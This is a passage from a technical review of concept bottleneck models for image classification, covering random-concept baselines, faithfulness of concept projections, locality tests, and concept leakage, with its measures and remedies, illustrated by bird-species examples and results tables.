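| ImageNet, backbone trained on ImageNet | 41.5 / 62.0 | 60.3 / 67.9 | 73.2 / 74.0 |

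Limiting the number of concepts usually exposes the random directions, but not on the birds. With the backbone trained on birds, the random directions beat the label-free model on both measures, while with CLIP they scored only 25.4% at an NEC of 5. The bird backbone probably already groups photographs by species, so almost any few directions are enough to separate the species.

Limiting the number of concepts also fails to rule out meaningless ones if the labels reveal the class. De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza", and in their examples the model still predicted the right species using only one or two of them. VLG-CBM's detector checks for a phrase only in the classes it was listed for, so even a mistaken "bird pizza" label indicates the species.

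Changing the model's structure may help. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy of decisions instead of giving them all to one head. With random concepts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 75%, and the paper concludes that ordinary, flat CBMs are more prone to hiding meaningless concepts behind high accuracy.

### Why random scores are enough

Random scores can work because enough of them preserve the whole representation. Schmalwasser and colleagues show this exactly for a simplified case. Suppose a representation a has d numbers, but the representations of all images lie in a flat subspace with only m dimensions. Then a = Uz, where z is a list of m coordinates and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. Let P be a table of random numbers with K rows, one for each "concept". The scores are

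s = Pa = PUz = Mz, where M = PU

If K is at least m, then with probability 1 no column of M is a combination of the others. That makes it possible to work backwards from the scores:

z = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀs, and a = Uz

The head can then apply the original network's last layer, W, to the recovered representation, which gives the class totals WU(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀs. Everything before s is a fixed matrix, so an ordinary linear head can do the whole calculation. The proof also covers scores that have passed through a reversible function such as tanh, but the head must first undo that function, which a linear head can't do.

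As an invented example, take a representation with two numbers, a₁ and a₂, that fill their whole plane, so that U drops out. Three scores combine them with coefficients that stand in for random draws:

s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂

s₂ = 2a₁ + a₂

s₃ = 2a₁ − 2a₂

The formula for z then gives

a₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂ + 2s₃)/9

a₂ = (2s₁ + s₂ − 2s₃)/9

A photograph with the representation (3, 1) gets the scores 5, 7 and 4. Putting these into the two equations gives 27/9 = 3 and 9/9 = 1, the original numbers.

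Suppose the original network computes its total for "crow" as 2a₁ − a₂, which is 5 for this photograph. Substituting the two equations turns this into (s₂ + 2s₃)/3, which gives the same total for this and every other photograph. If an engineer names the scores "black wings", "yellow belly" and "hooked beak", the model's explanation will show that the yellow belly added 2.33 to the crow total and the hooked beak added 2.67. The prediction and the arithmetic would be correct whatever names the engineer chose.

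One score would not have been enough, because the representation (1, 2) also gives s₁ = 5 but has a crow total of 0. Two scores are enough here, so the third is redundant. By the same argument, if the 512 numbers in the bird network varied in only 50 dimensions, 50 random scores would be enough, which is fewer than half the number of named bird attributes.

Real representations aren't exactly flat, but the argument still holds approximately. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the representation varies in all d dimensions and prove that k random scores can imitate a linear classifier with weights w to within an expected squared error of at most

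λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the representation's largest variance in any direction. With d = 512, this limit falls to a quarter of its starting value at 384 scores and to zero at 512. Representations may also lie on a curved surface. In that case, the number of random scores needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's own dimension but only with the logarithm of d, although the head may have to be non-linear to use them. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the explanation by training a linear decoder to rebuild real representations from random scores. The decoder's error fell as they added scores, while the head's accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck.

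The same thing can happen when the concept projection is trained. Tapli and colleagues point out that a linear projection followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear map from the representation to the answer, and they conclude that the concepts become redundant. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because with fewer concepts than dimensions, the projection and head can't always reproduce the map that a direct classifier would learn, and a sparse head can't combine the scores freely. These limits are why random directions did much worse than real concepts in most rows of the table at an NEC of 5.

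They propose adding a hidden layer with a ReLU to the concept projection so that the two tables no longer merge into one. This should make accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts, but it doesn't make the concepts' names correct, because non-linear scores can also preserve most of the representation.

### What would make a concept projection faithful?

Since accuracy on the task can't settle the matter, Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without mentioning the head. A concept projection p is faithful if it minimises

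E[L(p(f(x)), c)]

where c lists the true concepts of image x, L measures the difference between scores and true concepts, and the average is over the images of the task itself. A "black wings" score therefore has to follow black wings on the birds that the system will classify, however well it does on other pictures.

A faithful projection can still be inaccurate, because the backbone may have discarded information the projection needs. Unfaithfulness in this sense can also occur without leakage, and leakage without unfaithfulness.

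The two usual substitutes for true concept labels are a separate set of labelled images and labels from another model. Either can make the projection unfaithful.

### Learning a concept from the wrong images

Suppose engineers learn "striped" from pictures of fabric and then use the score on birds. The word means the same in both places, but the backbone may represent striped fabric and striped feathers differently. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known result to limit the damage:

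J_task ≤ J_aux + ½D + Ω + λ

J_task is the average absolute error of the concept scores on the task's images. The four terms on the right have the following meanings:

- J_aux is the same error on the images that taught the concept. Engineers can measure it on examples they have set aside.
- D measures how different the two sets of images look to the backbone. To estimate it, engineers train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart from their representations. If it is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, D is about 2(1 − 2ε).
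- Ω allows for having only a limited number of images. It shrinks as the sets grow and is the same for every comparison that uses equally large sets and the same kind of projection.
- λ is the combined error, on both sets, of the single projection that does best on the two together.

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and D is 0. If it errs in 10% of cases, D is 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the limit. For scores between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1 anyway, so a limit that high guarantees almost nothing. D is more useful for comparing candidate sources of concept images.

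D closely tracked the actual change in concept error, with a correlation above 0.9 across pairs of four image sets in an artificial dataset. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test with the bird photographs and Broden, a collection of images with many concept labels, though two collections provide limited evidence.

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because the concept keeps its meaning. But even if "striped" means the same thing for fabric and feathers, one direction in the representation may not detect both, so λ may be large for a linear projection. The meaning can also change. To compare birds with Broden, the researchers had to match "upperparts" to "body", which are not quite the same. A large D doesn't necessarily indicate a problem either, because the two sets may differ only in something that doesn't affect the concept, such as the background.

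### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

Labelling the task's own images avoids covariate shift, but the labels may be wrong. The effect of these errors depends on whether they correlate with something the backbone represents.

When engineers fit a standard linear projection, training ends when the activations can't explain any more of the gap between scores and labels. For each activation fⱼ, the average of (score − label) × fⱼ is then zero. If the labels come from a model, call them c̃, and call the true ones c*. The finished projection is also the best one for the true labels only if

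E[(c̃ − c*) fⱼ] = 0 for every j

In other words, the labelling mistakes must have no linear relationship with any activation.

Suppose there are ten photographs and an activation that is 1 when there is water and −1 when there isn't. If the labelling model wrongly adds "boat" to two pictures of open water, each mistake contributes 1 × 1, and the average over the ten photographs is 0.2. Training will then make the "boat" score respond partly to water. If the model instead adds a boat to one picture with water and misses a real boat in another picture with water, the contributions are 1 and −1, which cancel.

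Schmalwasser and colleagues treat randomly flipped labels as harmless for this reason. Such flips don't strictly satisfy the equation, because they always turn a true yes into a no and a true no into a yes, so the mistakes are related to the concept. They do little harm for a slightly different reason. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The fitted scores move towards the middle, but a cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two groups. A mistake that always accompanies water, however, moves the boundary, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

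### Testing the scores with a head that can't adapt

To observe these failures directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, an artificial dataset of geometric objects on white backgrounds. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, as in "red striped square", so the true concepts are always known. They trained a small image network to identify the objects in pictures of several objects, then froze it. The concept models' task was to classify pictures of single objects into 36 classes, where random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

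They learned the concepts in eight ways and gave each set of the resulting concept scores to two heads. The learned head was trained on the scores in the usual way. The oracle head used the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes and couldn't adapt to wrong scores. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, both heads should do well. All figures are percentages.

| How the concepts were learned | Concepts right on the task's images | Learned head | Oracle head |
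|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns with the concept | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
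| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned head's accuracy is almost the same in every row, so you can't tell from it that some of the scores are badly wrong. With concepts learned from abstract patterns, the oracle head's accuracy fell to 21%. With labels from Grounding DINO, the detector that VLG-CBM uses, the oracle head was barely better than guessing. Random mistakes in a quarter of the labels lowered its accuracy by only two points.

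Concept accuracy can also mislead. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a model that answered "no" to every concept would be right most of the time. This may explain why the detector's concepts were 85% right but almost useless, since Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it rarely recognised them. Conversely, the oracle head in the second row was 99% accurate even though the concepts were only 70% right, probably because the scores were in the right order but the cut-offs were in the wrong place.

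The researchers also measured the cosine of the angle between each concept's direction and the one learned from true labels. The cosine was 0.96 for concepts learned from the task's images and 0.47 for the abstract patterns. It was only 0.02 with the random label noise, even though those concepts were 98% accurate. So a low cosine doesn't prove that a concept has failed, at least when different methods produced the two directions.

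An artificial dataset makes this test possible because it leaves no doubt about whether an object is red. The test shows that a concept model can solve its task perfectly with scores that don't measure the concepts they are named after, but it can't show how often this happens with real photographs. Grounding DINO learned from natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the unfamiliar shapes, so its 4% is weak evidence of how well it labels birds.

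They did look for patterned mistakes on the first 50 bird attributes, and found that all three labelling models' mistakes were significantly correlated with the backbone's activations. But they counted any disagreement with the human labels as a mistake, and the human labels for these birds are noisy too. If people consistently confuse two colours on certain species, their errors will also correlate with the activations. The bird result makes it likely that the problem exists outside artificial data, but it doesn't measure how much the problem worsens the explanations.

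### The right concept from the wrong part of the image

A concept's score can be right on nearly every image and still depend on something other than that concept. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, build on earlier studies of false associations between concepts, including the 2021 paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They test in three ways whether each score depends only on the part of the image that contains the concept.

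In the masking test, they black out one part of a photograph and measure how much each score changes. The "tail colour" score should change when the tail is hidden and stay the same when another part is hidden. On the birds, hiding the relevant part changed the scores by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. For a label-free CBM, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour correctly with the tail covered, apparently from the head and body. The difference was larger on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, at 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

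The adversarial test keeps the relevant part of the image fixed and searches for the change to the rest that moves the score the most. The images were simple pictures with a triangle or a square in each position, chosen independently, so one shape gave no clue about another. Every network identified every shape correctly, but changes elsewhere in the image still moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth seemed to matter more than the number of weights. Retraining the networks to resist such changes didn't solve the problem.

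This result is less worrying than it looks because the search can produce images that no camera would. In the masking test on these artificial pictures, hiding the right shape changed a seven-layer network's scores by 0.500, while hiding another shape changed them by only 0.052. So the network relied mainly on the right part of the image in ordinary use, although someone could construct an image that fooled it.

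The remaining test compares real images that share a concept's true value but differ in other ways, and records the largest difference in the score. An ordinary labelling error would also raise this figure, so the test is less specific. The figure improved when the training data contained more combinations of concepts, falling to 0.06 on the artificial pictures and 0.14 on the birds and COCO with half of the available combinations.

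Raman and colleagues also prove that a network can predict a concept accurately without using the part of the image that shows it. Suppose there are s clues from other concepts. Each occurs in at least a fraction β of images, and when it occurs, it predicts the concept with an error of at most α. The total error can then be as low as α + (1 − β)ˢ. With ten clues, β = 0.3 and α = 0.02, this is about 0.05, so the network would predict the concept correctly about 95% of the time.

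The cleaned bird labels make this shortcut even easier because they are the same for every bird of a species. A network that recognises the species from a bird's head can therefore get every tail label right.

Birdwatchers also infer attributes they can't see, since someone who recognises a crow by its head knows that its tail is black. This is a sensible way to guess a hidden attribute, but it can make the explanation misleading. If a network infers bone spurs from a narrowed joint, a doctor who sees both concepts listed will think there are two independent signs of arthritis when there is only one.

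Other researchers have used heat maps, which mark the pixels that affect a score, to find similar problems. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that most concepts in earlier label-free models depended on irrelevant regions or on several body parts at once. Its evidence consists partly of selected examples, so it doesn't establish how common the fault is. The paper proposes a model whose heat maps fall on the right parts. Kazmierczak et al. (2026), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to locate the pixels that correspond to a concept.

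### Which checks work without true concept labels?

A check is most useful to engineers if it works without the labels they lacked. The simplest such check is to train the same model with random or irrelevant concepts, which Tapli and colleagues argue should become standard. If accuracy hardly changes, it isn't evidence that the real concept names mean anything.

They also propose a measure for use before training. A model such as CLIP scores how well each concept matches an image. The scores are rescaled into shares qₖ that add up to 1, and the measure is the entropy of these shares, −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. With four concepts, equal shares give 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. A low average across images suggests that only a few concepts fit each image, as one would expect from a relevant list. But entropy measures how selective the matches are, so it is also low when the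 model confidently matches images to the wrong concept.

| Check | Needs true concept labels for the task's images? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with random concepts | No | The task's own labels |
| Entropy of the concept list | No | A model that matches images to words |
| D, the difference between image sets | Not in principle | The images used to learn the concepts |
| Masking and adversarial tests | No | The position of each concept in the image |
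| Oracle head | No, if the rule is known | The correct rule from concepts to answers |
| Comparison of images with the same concept | Yes | – |
| Size and pattern of labelling mistakes | Yes | – |

Schmalwasser and colleagues say that D needs no concept labels from the task. But in their published procedure, they choose task images without the concept, so someone has to know that it is absent. Engineers could avoid this by taking all their examples from the other collection.

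The measure of patterned mistakes needs labels and can be unreliable. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation between mistakes and activations, where lower is better. On Elements, the correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranked first. The oracle head's scores reversed that ranking, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. Three models are too few to reject the measure, but the result is a reason not to choose a labelling model by this correlation alone.

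An oracle head may be easier to build outside the laboratory than it seems. For birds, a field guide lists the attributes of each species, so engineers could write the rule without labelling any photographs. The oracle head would still fail to detect a concept score that infers the tail's colour from the bird's head, so they would also need the masking test. Where no such rule exists, people can label the concepts in a random sample of task images. With 200 images, an observed concept accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Labelling all 112 bird attributes in those images would take 22,400 yes-or-no answers.

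## What if the concept scores carry more than their names say?

A "black wings" score can be right about every photograph and still mislead a reader. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and half of the photographs show each. Both birds have black wings, so the true label is always 1 and gives no help. But the network gives crows a score of 0.95 and ravens a score of 0.75. Both numbers mean "yes", so a check that counts anything above 0.5 as a yes finds no mistakes. A head can still separate the two species perfectly with

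crow total = 10 × (score − 0.85)

which is 1 for every crow and −1 for every raven.

An explanation based on this sum would give black wings as the reason for choosing between the birds, although both have them. The extra information in the score, called leakage, also makes corrections go wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that a raven's wings are black and sets the score to 1, the total rises to 1.5 and the model changes its correct answer, "raven", to "crow".

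### Two kinds of leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are unrelated. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the example, the true label provides 0 bits about the species and the score provides 1 bit.

Let Ĉᵢ be the score for concept i, Cᵢ its true label, and Y the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, the score contains more information about the answer than the true label does:

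I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

In interconcept leakage, it contains more information about another concept than the true label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The comparison with the true label matters because black wings help to identify many birds and some attributes occur together, so only information beyond what the true label provides counts as leakage. If wing colour and beak shape were unrelated but the "black wings" score was slightly lower for birds with hooked beaks, that would be interconcept leakage.

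Joint training can reward leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. If the network rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the head can identify the animal by comparing the two scores. This makes the concept scores slightly worse but the answers much better.

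In the crow and raven example, a gap between the two birds' scores adds little to the concept loss and can greatly reduce the task loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, a correct "yes" has a loss of 0.05 at a score of 0.95 and 0.29 at 0.75, so lowering the ravens' score adds 0.12 to the average concept loss. The gap can reduce the task loss from 0.69, the level for random guessing, almost to zero. It therefore reduces the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 6. A larger λ may only shrink the gap. Scores of 0.95 and 0.94 would add just 0.005 to the concept loss, and a head with large enough weights could still separate the two birds.

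### The experiments that established it

Leakage also occurs when the network learns the concepts before the task, although researchers first associated it with joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no fours or fives. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so every true label was "no" and a model using the labels could only guess whether a digit was odd. They trained the concept network, froze it, and trained a second network on its two scores, which predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy.

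This was possible because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so digits that are all "not a four" still get different scores. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to predict correctly, 86% of the time, whether a digit was odd or even. The example is extreme, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that the amount of leakage depends on the network's design and training.

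In a second experiment, the researchers left out a concept that the task required. The simulated data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were. Two true labels determine the answer when they agree but not when they differ, so a head given only those labels has an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with scores for the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each score also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that carried information only about its own concept would give 0.5.

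Mahinpei and colleagues tried two obvious repairs, and both failed. The first was to give the model an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it. The second was concept whitening, which makes the numbers in a representation uncorrelated, but uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, if a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², their correlation is zero even though a determines b.

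### When the concepts are incomplete

The second experiment shows why missing concepts encourage leakage. The formal condition for a complete set of concepts is

I(Y; X | C) = 0

where X is the input and C contains all the true concept labels. Once someone knows C, the input provides no further information about the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that CBMs assume this implicitly. Havasi and colleagues turn the condition into a completeness score between 0 and 1:

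completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

In the simulation with three concepts, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. The two known labels determine the answer half of the time, so they provide 0.5 bits. The jointly trained model's AUC suggests that the input contains nearly the whole bit, which makes the completeness about 0.5. The completeness is 0 for crows and ravens when "black wings" is the only concept.

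### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced one measure for each kind of leakage. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compute the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose there are four equally common species, so H(Y) is 2 bits. If two of them have black wings, the true label provides 1 bit. If the "black wings" score has a different value for each species, it provides 2 bits, and CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

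The interconcept leakage (ICL) of concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)] / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)))

This compares two scores with each other, while the earlier inequality compared a score with another concept's true label.

Scores can take any value in a range, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information. Moreau and colleagues draw a smooth curve showing how common each score is among all examples, and another for each class. They average the logarithm of the ratio between the class curve and the overall curve. If the curves are the same for every class, the estimate is zero.

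CTL measures leakage one concept at a time, so it can miss leakage spread over several. Suppose the "fur" and "tail" scores both vary widely with the lighting, but "fur" is always 0.02 higher than "tail" for cats and 0.02 lower for dogs. The difference between the scores then always identifies the animal, even though either score alone reveals almost nothing about it.

According to Parisini and colleagues, the two measures strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, better than earlier measures do. They also used the measures to look for the causes of leakage. Moreau and colleagues list three causes: too little training on the concept labels, an incomplete set of concepts, and a head of the wrong form. A head of the wrong form can cause leakage even when the set of concepts is complete. For example, a species may be recognisable by its medium size, but a linear head can't favour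 the middle of the "size" score. The network can compensate by giving that species a higher score than its size warrants.

### Passing on only yes or no

The simplest remedy is to round each score before it reaches the head. The crow's 0.95 and the raven's 0.75 both become 1, so the gap disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. A head that used unrounded scores was highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage. With rounded scores, its accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, as it should.

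Rounding doesn't stop all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot of information about the digits. Ten yes-or-no concepts can divide images into up to 1,024 groups. Rounding also removes useful information about uncertainty, for example when the wings are partly hidden.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies that show how much rounding reduces accuracy. The animal photographs come from the Animals with Attributes 2 collection. The columns headed "with penalty" show the effect of a training penalty the paper proposes. All figures are percentages.

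| Model | Birds | Birds, with penalty | Animals | Animals, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts, independent training | 64.4 | 69.1 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Yes-or-no concepts, joint training | 65.0 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Unrounded scores, joint training | 70.8 | 72.6 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Concepts predicted one after another | 76.1 | 77.4 | 88.4 | 87.9 |
| Ordinary network | 91.9 | – | 89.3 | – |

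Under joint training, yes-or-no concepts lower accuracy by 5.8 points on the birds and 2.3 on the animals. All the bird models are also far less accurate than the ordinary network, because they predict some attributes wrongly. A concept accuracy of 95.6%, which is typical in this study, means about five mistakes among the 112 attributes of each bird. Missing concepts can't explain the gap. Each species has its own attribute profile, so the cleaned bird attributes are complete by construction, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes.

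Havasi and colleagues blame part of the loss on predicting each concept separately. Fur and scales rule each other out, for example, but separate predictions can include both. Their model instead predicts the concepts one after another, each from the input and all the earlier concepts. In the table, this model is more accurate than the one with unrounded scores. But each concept now depends on the others, and Galliamov and colleagues object that this makes the concepts harder to separate.

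When the set of named concepts is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a small group of unnamed yes-or-no units that the head uses along with the named concepts. If an engineer switches the side channel off, a small extra network estimates the unnamed units from the named concepts, so the prediction depends only on the named ones. This lets users choose between higher accuracy with a partial explanation and lower accuracy with a full one.

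### Penalising the extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the ordinary training objective causes this. The objective requires each score to contain its concept but does not limit what else the score contains. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire photograph and still meet the requirement.

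They therefore penalise I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ), the information a score contains about the input beyond the concept's true label. In practice, they give each yes-or-no concept a target of 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and penalise the squared distance between the score and its target. Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the penalty pushes both species' black-wing scores towards 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which hides small differences between scores. If the two species' scores differed by 0.2, a head using one noisy score would identify the bird correctly only 54% of the time.

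The fixed targets also make corrections simpler. Koh and colleagues had to replace a score with a high or low percentile from the training data. Here, a user who confirms that the wings are black sets the score to 3, the value already associated with black wings during training.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise I(Ĉ; X), all the information that the scores contain about the input. For one score computed from the input alone, the two penalties are related by

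I(Ĉᵢ; X) = I(Ĉᵢ; Cᵢ) + I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ)

The first term on the right is information about the concept, which the model needs, and the second is the extra information. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second term. Galliamov and colleagues penalise both and rely on the concept loss to preserve the information about the concept.

Galliamov and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that the penalty consistently improves accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 4.7 points for all four bird models shown above, but it fell slightly for three of the four models on the animal dataset. On a third dataset, of everyday objects, a jointly trained model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%.

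They also report less leakage and better responses to interventions. Leaked information helps the head predict, so removing it should lower accuracy if nothing else changes. The accuracy gains are therefore not evidence of less leakage. The penalty may have improved accuracy by reducing overfitting, as limiting what a network can store often does.

If the concepts are incomplete, a penalty that removes leakage inevitably makes predictions worse, because a head whose scores contain only the true concept labels can't do better than the best prediction from those labels. In the simulation by Mahinpei and colleagues, removing all leakage would lower the AUC from 0.999 to at most 0.875.

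### Training against leakage with a more flexible head

Moreau and colleagues combine two remedies in their f-CBM model. The first adds a squared version of CTL to the training objective. Squaring also penalises scores that contain less information about the answer than the labels do. The researchers introduce this penalty gradually so that the network can learn the concepts first.

The second remedy is a more flexible head, a one-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network. This is an additive model with a separate curve for each concept and class. A curve can peak at medium sizes, so the concept network no longer needs to distort the size score to identify medium-sized birds.

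They tested each part on news articles with photographs, which the model sorted into sport, music, food and technology. Replacing a linear head with the flexible one reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and roughly halved the concept error, while accuracy hardly changed. Adding the leakage penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%.

The concept "athletic performance" shows the effect. Early in training, its scores were highest for sports articles, as expected, but they also differed among food, music and technology articles for no good reason. By the end, the scores for those three classes were nearly the same.

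The next table compares f-CBM with other models on the larger of two backbones. CT-CBM selects concepts it can detect reliably and uses a side channel only during training. The bird task here has 15 species instead of 200.

| Model | News accuracy | News CTL | Bird accuracy | Bird CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent CBM | 97.9% | 0.025 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
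| Label-free CBM | 98.3% | 0.271 | 76.7% | 0.086 |
| CT-CBM | 98.5% | 0.281 | 77.8% | 0.065 |
| f-CBM | 98.2% | 0.004 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

On the bird dataset, the independent model leaks less than f-CBM, although Moreau and colleagues write that f-CBM leaks less than its competitors on every dataset and backbone. The independent model's concept error is also less than a third of f-CBM's (0.081 against 0.273). f-CBM is much more accurate than the other concept models on this task, but still 10.5 points below the ordinary network.

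The labels also limit what we can conclude from these figures. For the news articles, the "true" concept values are similarity scores from two other models. If those models already give food articles a slightly higher score for "athletic performance" than technology articles, f-CBM can copy that difference without affecting its CTL.

The intervention test on the news articles broadly supports the link that Parisini and colleagues found. As the researchers replaced more scores with label values, f-CBM steadily became more accurate, CT-CBM became less accurate, and the label-free model barely changed. But the independent model, which also leaks little, improved at first and then became slightly worse, so low leakage doesn't guarantee that corrections will help.

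### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. People rarely know in advance every concept a task requires, and labelling them all is expensive. If the set is incomplete, a model without leakage must be less accurate than the input allows, and he thinks few users would accept that. He proposes controlling where the extra information goes instead.

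He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation has two parts. One part, C̄ᵢ, represents the concept and changes when a user intervenes. The other, Rᵢ, contains the rest and stays as it was. The representation has to meet two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the R parts contain everything about the answer that the true labels leave out.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The part that a user changes adds as much information about the answer as the concept's true label would.

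For the raven, the model would have one number for black wings and a separate, unnamed number that distinguishes ravens from crows. Setting "black wings" to 1 would not change the second number, and the answer would stay "raven".

To encourage this arrangement, he adds a third loss to joint training:

L_int = E[L_Y(h(g(x | C := c)), y)]

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after replacing every concept with its true label, h is the head, and L_Y is the usual loss on the answer. The model therefore has to answer correctly even after a user has corrected every concept.

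His proof that this produces sufficiency is short. After the replacement, the head receives C and R. The lowest loss it can then reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the information in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough and that interventions leave R unchanged. It doesn't show that training will produce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected number directly is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere.

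He tested the idea on the bird photographs with an incomplete set of only 22 attributes. The two models were an independent CBM, which leaks very little, and a hybrid with 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 concepts.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC of concept scores | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid also responded well to interventions. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected. Without L_int, correcting the hybrid's concepts hardly improved its answers.

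He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two linear heads. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the hybrid uses the concepts much as the independent model does, and that critics need to define the kind of interpretability they think leakage destroys.

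He also trained an ordinary network without any concept loss. During part of the training, he used L_int to replace the values of 22 chosen neurons with the true labels. The neurons' own values then predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 81%, which supports his expectation about localisation.

The method also worked on other datasets, though one required an extra step. That dataset, a collection of scenes, has 717 classes and only about 20 photographs per class, so 75% of the unnamed units were randomly switched off during training to stop them from memorising the examples.

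### What someone reading the scores still can't know

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, but they are compatible with the failures other researchers found. A correction overwrites extra information in the score itself, as with the raven, but not information in separate units.

The hybrid is 25.7 points more accurate than the independent model, so it is right where the independent model is wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Most of this advantage probably comes from the 500 unnamed units, and a user who reads only the 22 scores as an explanation cannot tell what those units responded to.

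The overlap between the largest weights doesn't solve this problem. Suppose five concepts each add 1.0 to a species' total, and 500 unnamed units each add 0.02. The five concepts have the largest weights and add 5 in all, but the unnamed units add 10, so a list of the top five reasons would leave out two thirds of the total.

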